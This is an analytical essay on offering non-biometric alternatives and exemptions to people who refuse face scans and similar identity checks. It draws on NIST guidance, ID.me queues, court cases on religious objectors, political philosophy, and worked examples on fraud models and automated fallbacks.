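The posted code is the better option for people who refuse cameras. An applicant in the contiguous United States has 21 days to return it. NIST considers the code a reasonable deterrent to large-scale fraud because criminals would need access to many confirmed addresses, but it warns that relatives could intercept the post.

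Even this option would not help a Hutterite who refuses all photographs. At the middle level, an applicant must present at least one document that NIST classes as "strong" or "superior". Both classes require a facial image or another biometric, so Alberta's old non-photo licence would not qualify. Applicants must also supply at least one government identifier, which could be a passport number for someone who refuses only a Social Security number. Anyone who refuses every official number could not meet the rule. At the highest level, providers must collect a biometric from everyone.

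NIST recommends two kinds of human help for people who cannot meet the normal requirements. A trusted referee is an employee trained to judge unusual cases, and an applicant reference is someone who vouches for the applicant. An elder could perhaps vouch for a member of a Hutterite colony. Providers must have a documented process for exceptions, but they decide which cases qualify. They must also offer an easy way to complain about failures and delays, though they run that process and assess how well it works themselves.

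Providers need exceptions even if nobody refuses, because NIST's guidelines allow a face matcher to reject up to one genuine person in 100. NIST also warns that criminals can use generative AI to forge faces and documents on video, and that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to some extent. Staff on video calls must therefore use unpredictable tests, such as asking applicants to pass an object in front of their face. These vulnerabilities give agencies a security reason to keep counters where staff can see people and their documents directly.

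### ID.me and the ten-hour queue

The company ID.me verifies identities for American government agencies, usually by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. At least 25 state agencies hired it during the pandemic to prevent fraud in unemployment benefits and other programmes. Between 10% and 15% of applicants could not get through the automated check, and ID.me sent them to a video call with its staff.

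In April 2021 the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claims, including nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022) adds that the company had stopped offering appointments because it thought they were "hindering efficiency". The two Democratic chairs released the figures to criticise ID.me, but the company had supplied them. In an earlier letter, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) cited reports of waits of hours to weeks and of people losing benefits.

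These applicants had a staffed alternative and did not have to explain why they chose it, but many could not realistically use it. A person using a borrowed phone or a library computer could not wait ten hours for a call, and a conscientious refuser would have faced the same wait.

A small shortage of staff can cause a long queue. In a hypothetical call center, 50 employees can each handle four calls an hour, but 240 people call every hour. After ten hours, 400 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two hours. If one caller in six could go to a counter instead, the queue would not form. This example fits what happened in New Jersey, where the state had also hired another company to verify people in person and the average wait was six minutes. The two chairs credited the in-person option for the short wait, which is plausible, though one state's experience is not enough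 to prove it.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, hired ID.me, which used face scans, in June 2021. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, attributes this partly to an earlier version of NIST's guidance, which required a biometric comparison for remote checks at the middle level. Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, did not offer one.

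The IRS planned to require selfies for online accounts by summer 2022, but dropped the plan on 7 February after Congress and others objected over privacy (The Tax Adviser, *IRS offers alternative to facial recognition*, 2022). Two weeks later, the IRS (2022) announced that taxpayers could instead have a live video interview without providing biometric data. It also promised to delete selfies already collected and said it aimed to introduce Login.gov after that year's filing deadline.

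More than three years later, Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) reported that ID.me was still the only option for these accounts. The IRS was considering using Login.gov, which had received the necessary certification in October 2024. According to the IRS's undated help page *Accessibility and compatibility features for signing in and creating an account*, people creating an ID.me account can choose between self-service and a "video chat agent". This is better than the states' 2021 system because taxpayers can choose the call without first failing a face scan.

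The IRS describes the video interview as free of biometric data because no software measures the face. That should satisfy somewho objects only to the creation of a biometric template. But the taxpayer still needs a camera and a government photo ID, and ID.me may keep a recording for up to 30 days. Taxpayers who cannot verify themselves online can phone the IRS or visit one of its offices.

Face matching also let more people into their accounts. A former IRS commissioner told the Senate in 2022 that about 70% of users passed ID.me's checks, compared with about 40% under the previous system, which asked personal questions. Some of those who failed were presumably fraudsters, but the old system must also have turned away many honest taxpayers. Abolishing face scans for everyone could therefore make access harder for people who do not mind them.

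The GAO found that the IRS received data on which route people chose, where they failed and how long verification took, but could not show that it had set measurable goals for the programme. The IRS might therefore see long waits for video calls without having set a maximum acceptable wait. ID.me replied that it had made human alternatives "a core part" of its service, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*. The IRS pays only for successful checks, which gives ID.me a reason to help people finish, but if the company earns the same for a selfie as for a video call, it also has a reason to steer people towards selfies.

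### Alternatives that exist in name only

| Text | Reason needed | Equal service required | Staffed route required | Cost to the user | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Digital ID Act | No | Nearly: "not substantially less favourable" | No | No stated limit, but a high fee might breach the equal-service test | ACCC oversight |
| China: face recognition measures | No | Must be "reasonable, convenient, and fast" | No | No rule on fees | Complaint to the authorities, which must report the outcome |
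| New Zealand: biometrics code | No | No, but the guide advises against needless delay | No | Guide advises against penalties | Complaint to the organisation, then to the Privacy Commissioner |
| United States: NIST guidelines | No, if the provider offers a non-biometric pathway | No | No, but recommended | A wait for the post, or a camera for a video call | Provider's own complaints process |

Of these laws and standards, NIST's guidelines make it easiest to offer an alternative in name only, because a provider can conform with a single biometric pathway and a written exceptions process that helps very few people. The new version may bring improvements, but the industry was still preparing for it in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*. New Zealand's Code makes it second easiest, because an organisation that can justify using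 a biometric scanner may also be able to justify having no alternative.

The Australian and Chinese rules are harder to satisfy with a token alternative. A ten-hour queue is not "fast", and it would probably be "substantially less favourable" than a login that takes minutes. But an Australian office could make its alternative hard to find, and a Chinese one could rely on a national rule that requires the scan. None of the four texts sets a maximum wait, so a person in a queue would have to persuade a regulator or the provider that the wait was too long, probably after she needed the money.

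## Exemption for objectors or an alternative for everyone

Beverly Butcher won his case against a coal company whose hand scanner already had a keypad attached. The Hutterites lost their case after Alberta abolished its licence without a photograph. These results suggest the hypothesis that objectors win where a workable alternative is already in use and lose where a court accepts that the system has to include everyone.

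### Testing the hypothesis

| Dispute | What they refused | Who objected | At stake | Another route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaring, Nebraska | Photograph | A Christian with her own reading of the Bible | Driving licence | Yes, for learners and some other drivers | Won |
| Wilson Colony, Alberta | Photograph | Hutterites | Driving licences | Abolished in 2003 | Lost |
| Mann Singh, Strasbourg | Bareheaded photograph | A Sikh | Driving licence | Withdrawn | Lost |
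| Mann Singh, UN committee | Bareheaded photograph | The same man | Passport | Withdrawn | Won, without binding force |
| Roy, United States | Supplying his daughter's number | A father of Abenaki descent | Welfare | No, but staff could find her file by name | Lost on use of the number, no binding ruling on supplying it |
| Skugar, Strasbourg | Having a tax number | Three Russian Christians | No service | Yes, passport details on tax forms from 2006 | Lost |
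| Butcher, West Virginia | Hand scan | An evangelical miner | Job | Yes, a keypad | Won |
| Degtiar, Ukraine | Chip card | A citizen who wanted a booklet | Identity document | Yes, for people who already held booklets | Won |
| Aadhaar, India | Biometric number | A Christian father and many secular challengers | Food, banking, phones, school | For some services | Won on banks, phones and schools, lost on welfare and tax |
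| Fingerprints, European Union | Fingerprints | A German citizen | Identity card | Yes, for young children and people unable to give prints | Lost on privacy |
| Jordan, United States | Filling in a birth record form | A Christian | Passport | Yes, the records office could send the information itself | Won at trial |
| Robinson, Jamaica | Compulsory enrolment | An opposition politician | Public services and freedom from a fine | Yes, existing documents | Won |

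In seven of these disputes, at least some people could already use an alternative. The challengers won five and lost two, over the Russian tax number and the European fingerprints. The Russian women lost because the court thought nobody had required them to do anything. The fingerprint case fits the hypothesis less well. Offices already had to issue some cards without prints, much as Butcher's employer already had a keypad, but the judges still rejected the privacy argument.

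Judges accepted that Alberta and India's welfare schemes needed near-complete coverage, and objectors lost both times. But this half of the hypothesis is almost circular, because a judge who describes the aim as a complete database has already ruled out exemptions. The description is part of the decision, so it can't explain it. Jamaica's government also wanted everyone to enrol, but the judges there held that wider coverage did not justify compulsion.

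Shingara Mann Singh's two cases come closest to a controlled comparison because he made almost the same claim in both. He lost in Strasbourg but won before the UN committee, which demanded more proof from France. Objectors generally did better where the government or employer had to prove that its rule was necessary, and worse where judges left that question to the authorities. The burden of proof therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether an alternative already exists, although an existing alternative gives the objector evidence that the service can run without the scan.

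This is an inference from a dozen prominent disputes. They are not a random sample, because people who gave in or found a local solution rarely go to court. A court ruling also doesn't always settle whether an objector gets the service. Lindsay Dyda lost her case in Michigan after the state had already agreed to stop asking for her Social Security number. Ukrainians who share Natalia Degtiar's objection still have to sue for each booklet.

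Objectors did not get stronger protection when more was at stake. In India, they won more protection over bank accounts and phones than over food, where the government could point to fraud against public funds. Secular objectors benefited mainly from rules that did not depend on conscience: data protection law in the Serco case, privacy in Jamaica and consent in Ukraine.

### Barry's argument against exemptions

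The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 2001 that exemptions from a general law rarely make sense. His example was a law requiring humane slaughter. He argued that either animal suffering is serious enough to ban certain methods for everyone, or people should decide for themselves whether to eat meat produced in those ways. Barry saw no coherent reason to ban the methods and then exempt religious slaughter. Critics call this the "pincer" argument, as Patten explains in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness* (2016), because a candidate for exemption is caught between the two options.

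The argument does not always favour the state when applied to identity checks. If face scans prevent enough fraud to justify requiring them of everybody, believers must comply too. But if a document would serve nearly as well, nobody should have to be scanned, whatever their reasons. The British regulator reached the second conclusion when it ordered Serco to stop scanning any of its staff.

Patten replies that a rule can be justified for most people and unjustified for a few. In his example of the Hutterites, most drivers lose almost nothing by having a photograph taken, so even a small gain in safety can justify the rule for them. The same gain may not be enough to justify it for someone who believes that posing for a photograph is a sin. This reply works only if religious commitments are more important than ordinary preferences, though Patten thinks some secular commitments may be equally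 important. It also requires that no independent standard of fairness, such as a rule about who is entitled to a scarce resource, settles the dispute.

The second condition limits what objectors can demand. A claimant who refuses a scan has no right to a larger ration than her neighbour, and nobody has to give up their share so that she can avoid it. She is asking to prove her entitlement in another way. Patten makes a similar point about pacifists, many of whom would accept dangerous public work as long as they did not have to kill.

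### An exemption for sincere believers

The case for an exemption starts from the difference between a sin and an inconvenience. In her 2017 book *Liberalism's Religion*, the Oxford political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that the law should give weight to commitments people must keep to preserve their integrity. These include both perceived duties and practices central to a person's identity. Zala (2019), in *Laborde's Liberalism's Religion*, sets out the four considerations she uses to decide whether a law burdens such a commitment disproportionately:

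- how much it would cost the person to avoid the rule altogether
- how deeply the burdened practice is rooted in what the person sees as an obligation
- how closely the law serves equal justice, and whether it needs everyone to comply
- how much of the cost an exemption would shift to other people

The first consideration helps a woman who refuses a face match for food more than a farmer who refuses a licence photograph, because she cannot avoid the rule without going hungry. The third may count against her, since the check is meant to protect food for poor families. But the government would have to show that the scheme needs a face match from every recipient. If a supervisor can confirm who the woman is, one refusal does little to weaken that protection.

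Limiting the exemption to sincere believers keeps it small. Alberta had only 453 licences without photographs after 29 years. With so few exemptions, officials can examine each person's documents closely, and the provider can keep using the scanner for everyone else. Keeping the scanner matters because some automated checks help honest people get through, as the US Internal Revenue Service found when it replaced personal questions with face matching.

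Officials then have to decide who is sincere. In *The Integrity of Religious Believers*, Bou-Habib explains that Laborde's test depends on the claimant's own understanding of the religion, whatever other members think. The practice must be important to her and more than a whim. Atheists with deep moral commitments also qualify. Bou-Habib says a court need not take a person's word and may ask, for example, how steadfastly she has kept the commitment.

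Such questions worked well for Frances Quaring, who had blacked out the pictures on her food labels, but they are less useful when the technology is new. Someone facing her first face scan has had no chance to refuse one before, and a secular objector may have no congregation or pastor to support her account.

A sincerity test is also a poor way to detect fraud, because a sincere believer can commit fraud and a person who invents a religious objection may be using her real name. Suppose 200 sincere objectors and 50 pretenders apply, and the examiner accepts 90% of the sincere objectors and rejects 60% of the pretenders. The test turns away 20 sincere objectors and lets in 20 pretenders. Rejecting the other 30 pretenders prevents very little fraud if most of them only disliked cameras, and the office still has to check everyone's identity.

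In her *Reply* to her critics, Laborde argues that majority religions have a weaker claim to exemptions because they are less vulnerable to discrimination, while groups such as the Amish have a particularly strong claim. This is reasonable when a powerful church wants special treatment. But Tamara Skugar and her fellow applicants rejected their tax numbers even though the Russian church had said the numbers were harmless. A rule based on the size of a church would overlook minorities within it.

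### The case for no opt-out

The American legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that religious conscience has no stronger claim to exemptions than secular conscience. He also opposes exempting either kind of objector when this shifts a burden to other people. His example in *Reply to Five Critics of Why Tolerate Religion?* (2014) is vaccination. A vaccination scheme works only if nearly everyone takes part, so people who refuse free ride on the protection their neighbours provide.

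Identity systems can have the same problem. Honest customers pay for fraud through higher charges, taxpayers pay for false welfare claims, and someone has to pay for the staff who serve people who refuse the scan. If the alternative is less secure than the scan, criminals can pretend to object in order to use it. A rule without opt-outs avoids these costs, and officials don't have to judge anyone's conscience.

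The comparison with vaccination is strongest for one-to-many searches, which compare a face with many others in a database, because each person who refuses makes the search less effective but still benefits from it. It is much weaker for one-to-one checks. If a bank compares a customer's face only with her own passport, her neighbour's refusal does not make her check less accurate. His refusal burdens others only if the bank's alternative check costs more or lets through more fraud.

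Boucher and Laborde (2014), in *Why Tolerate Conscience?*, object that Leiter treats the existing distribution of burdens as if it were fair. A bank that closes its counters and requires customers to own a smartphone has already shifted the burden of travel, equipment and failed scans to some of them. A customer who asks for a counter is asking the bank to take back part of that burden. Whether this is unfair depends on how the bank and its customers should have shared the burden in the first place.

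Leiter answers that his argument covers only laws that really promote the general welfare, which he says includes fairness. This helps his argument in theory but weakens the practical case for refusing all exemptions. A government cannot rely on the vaccination example until it has shown that its check prevents enough fraud to justify shutting people out. India's women and child development ministry, for example, has published no estimate of the fraud its face match prevents.

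Leiter also accepts what he calls Hobbesian compromise, which means tolerating a practice because suppressing it would cause too much trouble. The Alberta rule was a good candidate for such a compromise because Hutterites drove without valid licences. But this kind of compromise protects people who can cause trouble better than it protects a pensioner who quietly goes without money.

### The case for a general alternative

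An alternative open to everyone treats religious and secular conscience equally, spares people from explaining their beliefs to an employer, and helps those who cannot pass the scan. It also meets much of Barry's objection to excusing only some people from a rule, because everyone follows the same rule and must prove their identity with either a scan or a document.

Zala's criticism of Laborde supports this approach. Laborde rejects the comparison between religion and disability, but Zala argues that she overlooks how the environment turns a physical impairment into a disability. A person who cannot blink can easily open an account at a counter that accepts identity papers, and so can a believer who will not face a camera. Their reasons are very different, but in both cases the bank creates the disadvantage by accepting only one kind of evidence.

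Recent work extends the idea to a right not to use the internet. The legal scholar Dariusz Kloza argues in *The right not to use the internet* (2024) that going online has become "a de facto obligation" for people exercising their rights or fulfilling their duties. In *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025) find support for a right to stay offline in the European rights to privacy, free expression and equal treatment, and in the idea of personal autonomy. They want key services such as banking and health care to offer non-digital access without extra fees or delay.

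Critics say that such a right could be very expensive, that it has no clear limits, and that companies might go offline to avoid scrutiny. Kużelewska and colleagues reply that the right would belong to individuals, would depend on context, and would not let people refuse technology in ways that harm others. They conclude that existing European rights are enough and that a separate human right is unrealistic for now, partly because many people worldwide still lack internet access.

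The cited precedents give uneven support to people who refuse by choice. In June 2022, France's Conseil d'État found that the government had acted unlawfully by making certain immigration applications available only online. It required alternatives for people who could not use the online procedure because of their circumstances and the tool's design, but recognised no general right to paper. A 2021 decree in the Belgian region of Wallonia goes further by keeping paper available to anyone who prefers it. Even this decree would not help a worker who refuses a face scanner at the factory gate, because she isn't being asked to go online.

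The best objection to a general alternative is that fraudsters can use it too. Let G be what a fraudster would gain, p<sub>a</sub> his chance of passing the alternative check, p<sub>s</sub> his chance of passing the scan, and d the extra cost of using the alternative. He will prefer the alternative if (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>s</sub>)G > d. Suppose he is after €5,000 and has a 3% chance of passing a document check but a 1% chance of passing the scan. The document check raises his expected gain by €100, so a trip or a wait that costs him less than that will not deter him from choosing it.

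The provider can respond by improving the document check or by limiting how much a new customer can withdraw. It could also make the alternative slower. Patten discusses a similar proposal by the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, under which conscripts could choose between combat and a longer period of civilian service. The extra length would keep enough people in the army without anyone examining their consciences. For identity checks, however, a deliberate delay would also punish people who did not choose the slower route, such as those with worn fingerprints or old phones, so the alternative should take only as long as the check requires.

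A general alternative should therefore be the default for essential services. It avoids testing objectors' sincerity and serves more people, and providers already need something like it for customers whose scans fail. But the cases do not show how many people would choose it if they didn't have to give a reason, so its cost is less certain than that of a narrow exemption. Governments could start with a staffed alternative at selected offices and publish how many people use it and how much fraud gets through.

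People whom the general alternative does not serve, such as a Hutterite with no photo ID to show at the counter, would still need an exemption. Only they should have to explain their objection. A provider that wants to offer no opt-out should have to estimate how much fraud an alternative would allow and explain why better document checks could not reduce it.

### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases are hypothetical, and the time limits are proposals.

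| | Face-scan time clock | Bank's remote account opening | Clinic that registers patients by face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | On a form before enrolment, or later with deletion of the template | On the first screen, before the camera opens | At the desk, at any visit |
| Fallback | A code on a keypad, with random checks by a supervisor | A document check by a clerk at a post office or partner branch | Name, birth date and address, then a coded wristband |
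| Time limit | From the first shift, with no delay to wages | A decision within two working days of the document check | Urgent care immediately, routine registration during the same visit |
| Evidence | Employee number, but no reason for refusing | The documents that banking rules require, but no reason for refusing | Enough to find the right record, but no reason for refusing |
| Remedy | Lost pay, cancellation of any discipline, and a claim to a tribunal | Review by an officer who can open the account, then a complaint to an ombudsman | An immediate decision by the duty manager, then a complaint to the health regulator |

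A warehouse with 400 workers installs a face scanner because some of them have been clocking in for absent colleagues. If it allows no opt-out, it could dismiss anyone who refuses. Under a narrow exemption, a religious objector would have to write to managers, as Butcher did, and a secular objector might have to argue that their objection was as serious as a religious one. A keypad open to all workers would let both clock in without having to justify their refusal.

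The employer is right that workers can share codes, but a supervisor could check one in ten keypad shifts at random. A worker who gets a colleague to enter his code on 20 shifts would then have about an 88% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.9^20). These checks would take far less of the supervisor's time than watching everyone arrive.

A worker who also refuses a personal code would need an exemption, perhaps a paper sheet that the supervisor signs. The employer could then ask exactly what she refuses and how she has acted on her belief before. It should not ask for a pastor's letter, because she may have reached the belief on her own.

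An online bank asks new customers for a selfie and a picture of their passport. It has the strongest case of the three for allowing no opt-out, since criminals can try stolen documents and AI-generated faces from anywhere in the world. Checking identity at a post office addresses much of that concern, because a clerk can handle the passport and see the person holding it, and a criminal would have to turn up in person for every account. The bank would pay the post office for each check and could not charge these customers more than those who use the scan.

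A narrow exemption would require the bank to judge the religious or moral beliefs of people it has never met, while the general alternative would require this only for people without any photographic document. The bank could ask such a customer for a birth certificate, tax records and a reference from someone it can trace, and limit withdrawals for the first three months. In the earlier example, a limit of €1,000 would reduce the fraudster's advantage from €100 to €20. Because the limit also restricts honest customers, it should end once the account has an ordinary history. If the law requires every bank customer to have a photographic document, the bank cannot grant this exemption unless the legislature changes the law.

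A clinic with 200,000 patients photographs people at the door and searches its records for a match. Its main concern is that a doctor who opens the wrong record could prescribe a dangerous drug. This risk is serious, but a face search can also bring up the wrong record. If comparisons are independent and the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, about 18% of searches through the whole database would produce at least one false match. Even with a stricter cutoff, staff should confirm the patient's name and birth date before treatment.

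Patients who refuse the face search can answer the same questions. A narrow exemption would mean questioning patients about their beliefs when they may be ill or frightened, and a rule without opt-outs could keep people away from treatment. Patients without papers should get urgent care on a temporary record, which staff can later merge with an older one. Staff should not enrol an unconscious patient in the face database until she can decide for herself.

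A patient who objects to any lasting record is harder to accommodate. Staff can treat a broken arm without one and explain the risks, but they cannot safely manage years of medication without recording what they prescribed. The clinic could offer to keep her record under a random code, separate from other databases, but it may reasonably insist on keeping some record.

### When a model treats refusal as a sign of fraud

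A bank can offer all these protections and still reject people who use them. Its fraud model may score them as riskier because, in past applications, people who declined the face scan committed fraud more often. None of the disputes compared above depended on such a score, so the following example is an inference about how one could work.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a fraudster, and 20% of fraudsters and 2% of honest applicants refuse the scan. Among a million applicants, 200 fraudsters and 19,980 honest people would refuse. About 1% of refusers would be fraudsters, ten times the rate among all applicants. The model's pattern is real, but a bank that rejected every refuser would turn away about 100 honest people for each fraudster it stopped.

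The pattern can also reinforce itself. If honest people learn that refusing leads to rejection, many will give in or go elsewhere. If only 0.2% of honest applicants refused and fraudsters behaved as before, fraudsters would make up about 9% of refusers. Refusal would then seem to give the model stronger evidence of fraud, even though the remaining objectors were no less honest. The bank would also learn little from the people it rejected, because it would never see how they would have used their accounts.

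The bank's best argument is that a refusal is useful information, which it should not ignore when fraud harms its other customers. That information can justify a document check, which refusers have to pass anyway. If the check stops 95% of fraudsters and passes 95% of honest people, only about one in 1,900 refusers who pass will be a fraudster. They are a lower risk than the average unchecked applicant. If the bank still turns them away for having refused the scan, the opt-out is worthless.

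A fair rule would forbid the bank from counting refusal against anyone who has passed the fallback check. Deleting the "refused" field from the model's data would not be enough, because a missing biometric template or a visit to the post office could still reveal the refusal. An auditor should compare rejection rates between people with similar documents who used the scan and those who did not. If refusers are rejected more often, the bank should have to justify the difference with evidence from their documents or conduct, such as an altered passport.

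This protection should not depend on religion. The model's data doesn't include the reason someone refused, and adding it would require the bank to collect sensitive information about belief. A record of religious objectors would be dangerous in a country that persecutes them.

### When a model runs the fallback

Providers will want to automate the alternative too. A software agent can answer calls at night, read a birth certificate and guide someone through a form. It could have shortened the ten-hour queues for ID.me's video calls. People who cannot pass the first check may get help sooner from an agent than from an overworked clerk.

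Whether it also helps an objector depends on what the model does. Someone who refuses biometrics may accept software reading her tax documents. But if a phone agent turns her voice into a template, the provider has replaced one biometric check with another, perhaps without her noticing. Someone who objects to a machine deciding her case needs a human to decide it from the start, because deleting the template would not address her objection.

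An automated fallback also has to use different evidence from the first check, or it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a face matcher wrongly rejects one genuine person in 30. If a second check had the same error rate but failed independently, only one genuine person in 900 would fail both. But if the fallback sends the same photographs to the same matcher, nearly everyone it rejected the first time will fail again.

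One reasonable compromise is to let the model accept applicants on non-biometric evidence but leave every rejection to a person. If 1,000 people use the fallback in a month and the model accepts 900, staff review only 100. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, compared with 333 for reviewing everyone. Staff should also check a random sample of the accepted cases, because criminals will look for documents that the model wrongly approves.

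The reviewer must be able to ask for other evidence and overrule the model. India's Supreme Court ordered this kind of review only for accessibility problems. Extending it to everyone who uses the fallback would let a disabled customer and a conscientious objector go to the same officer, and neither would have to persuade the officer that her reason qualified.
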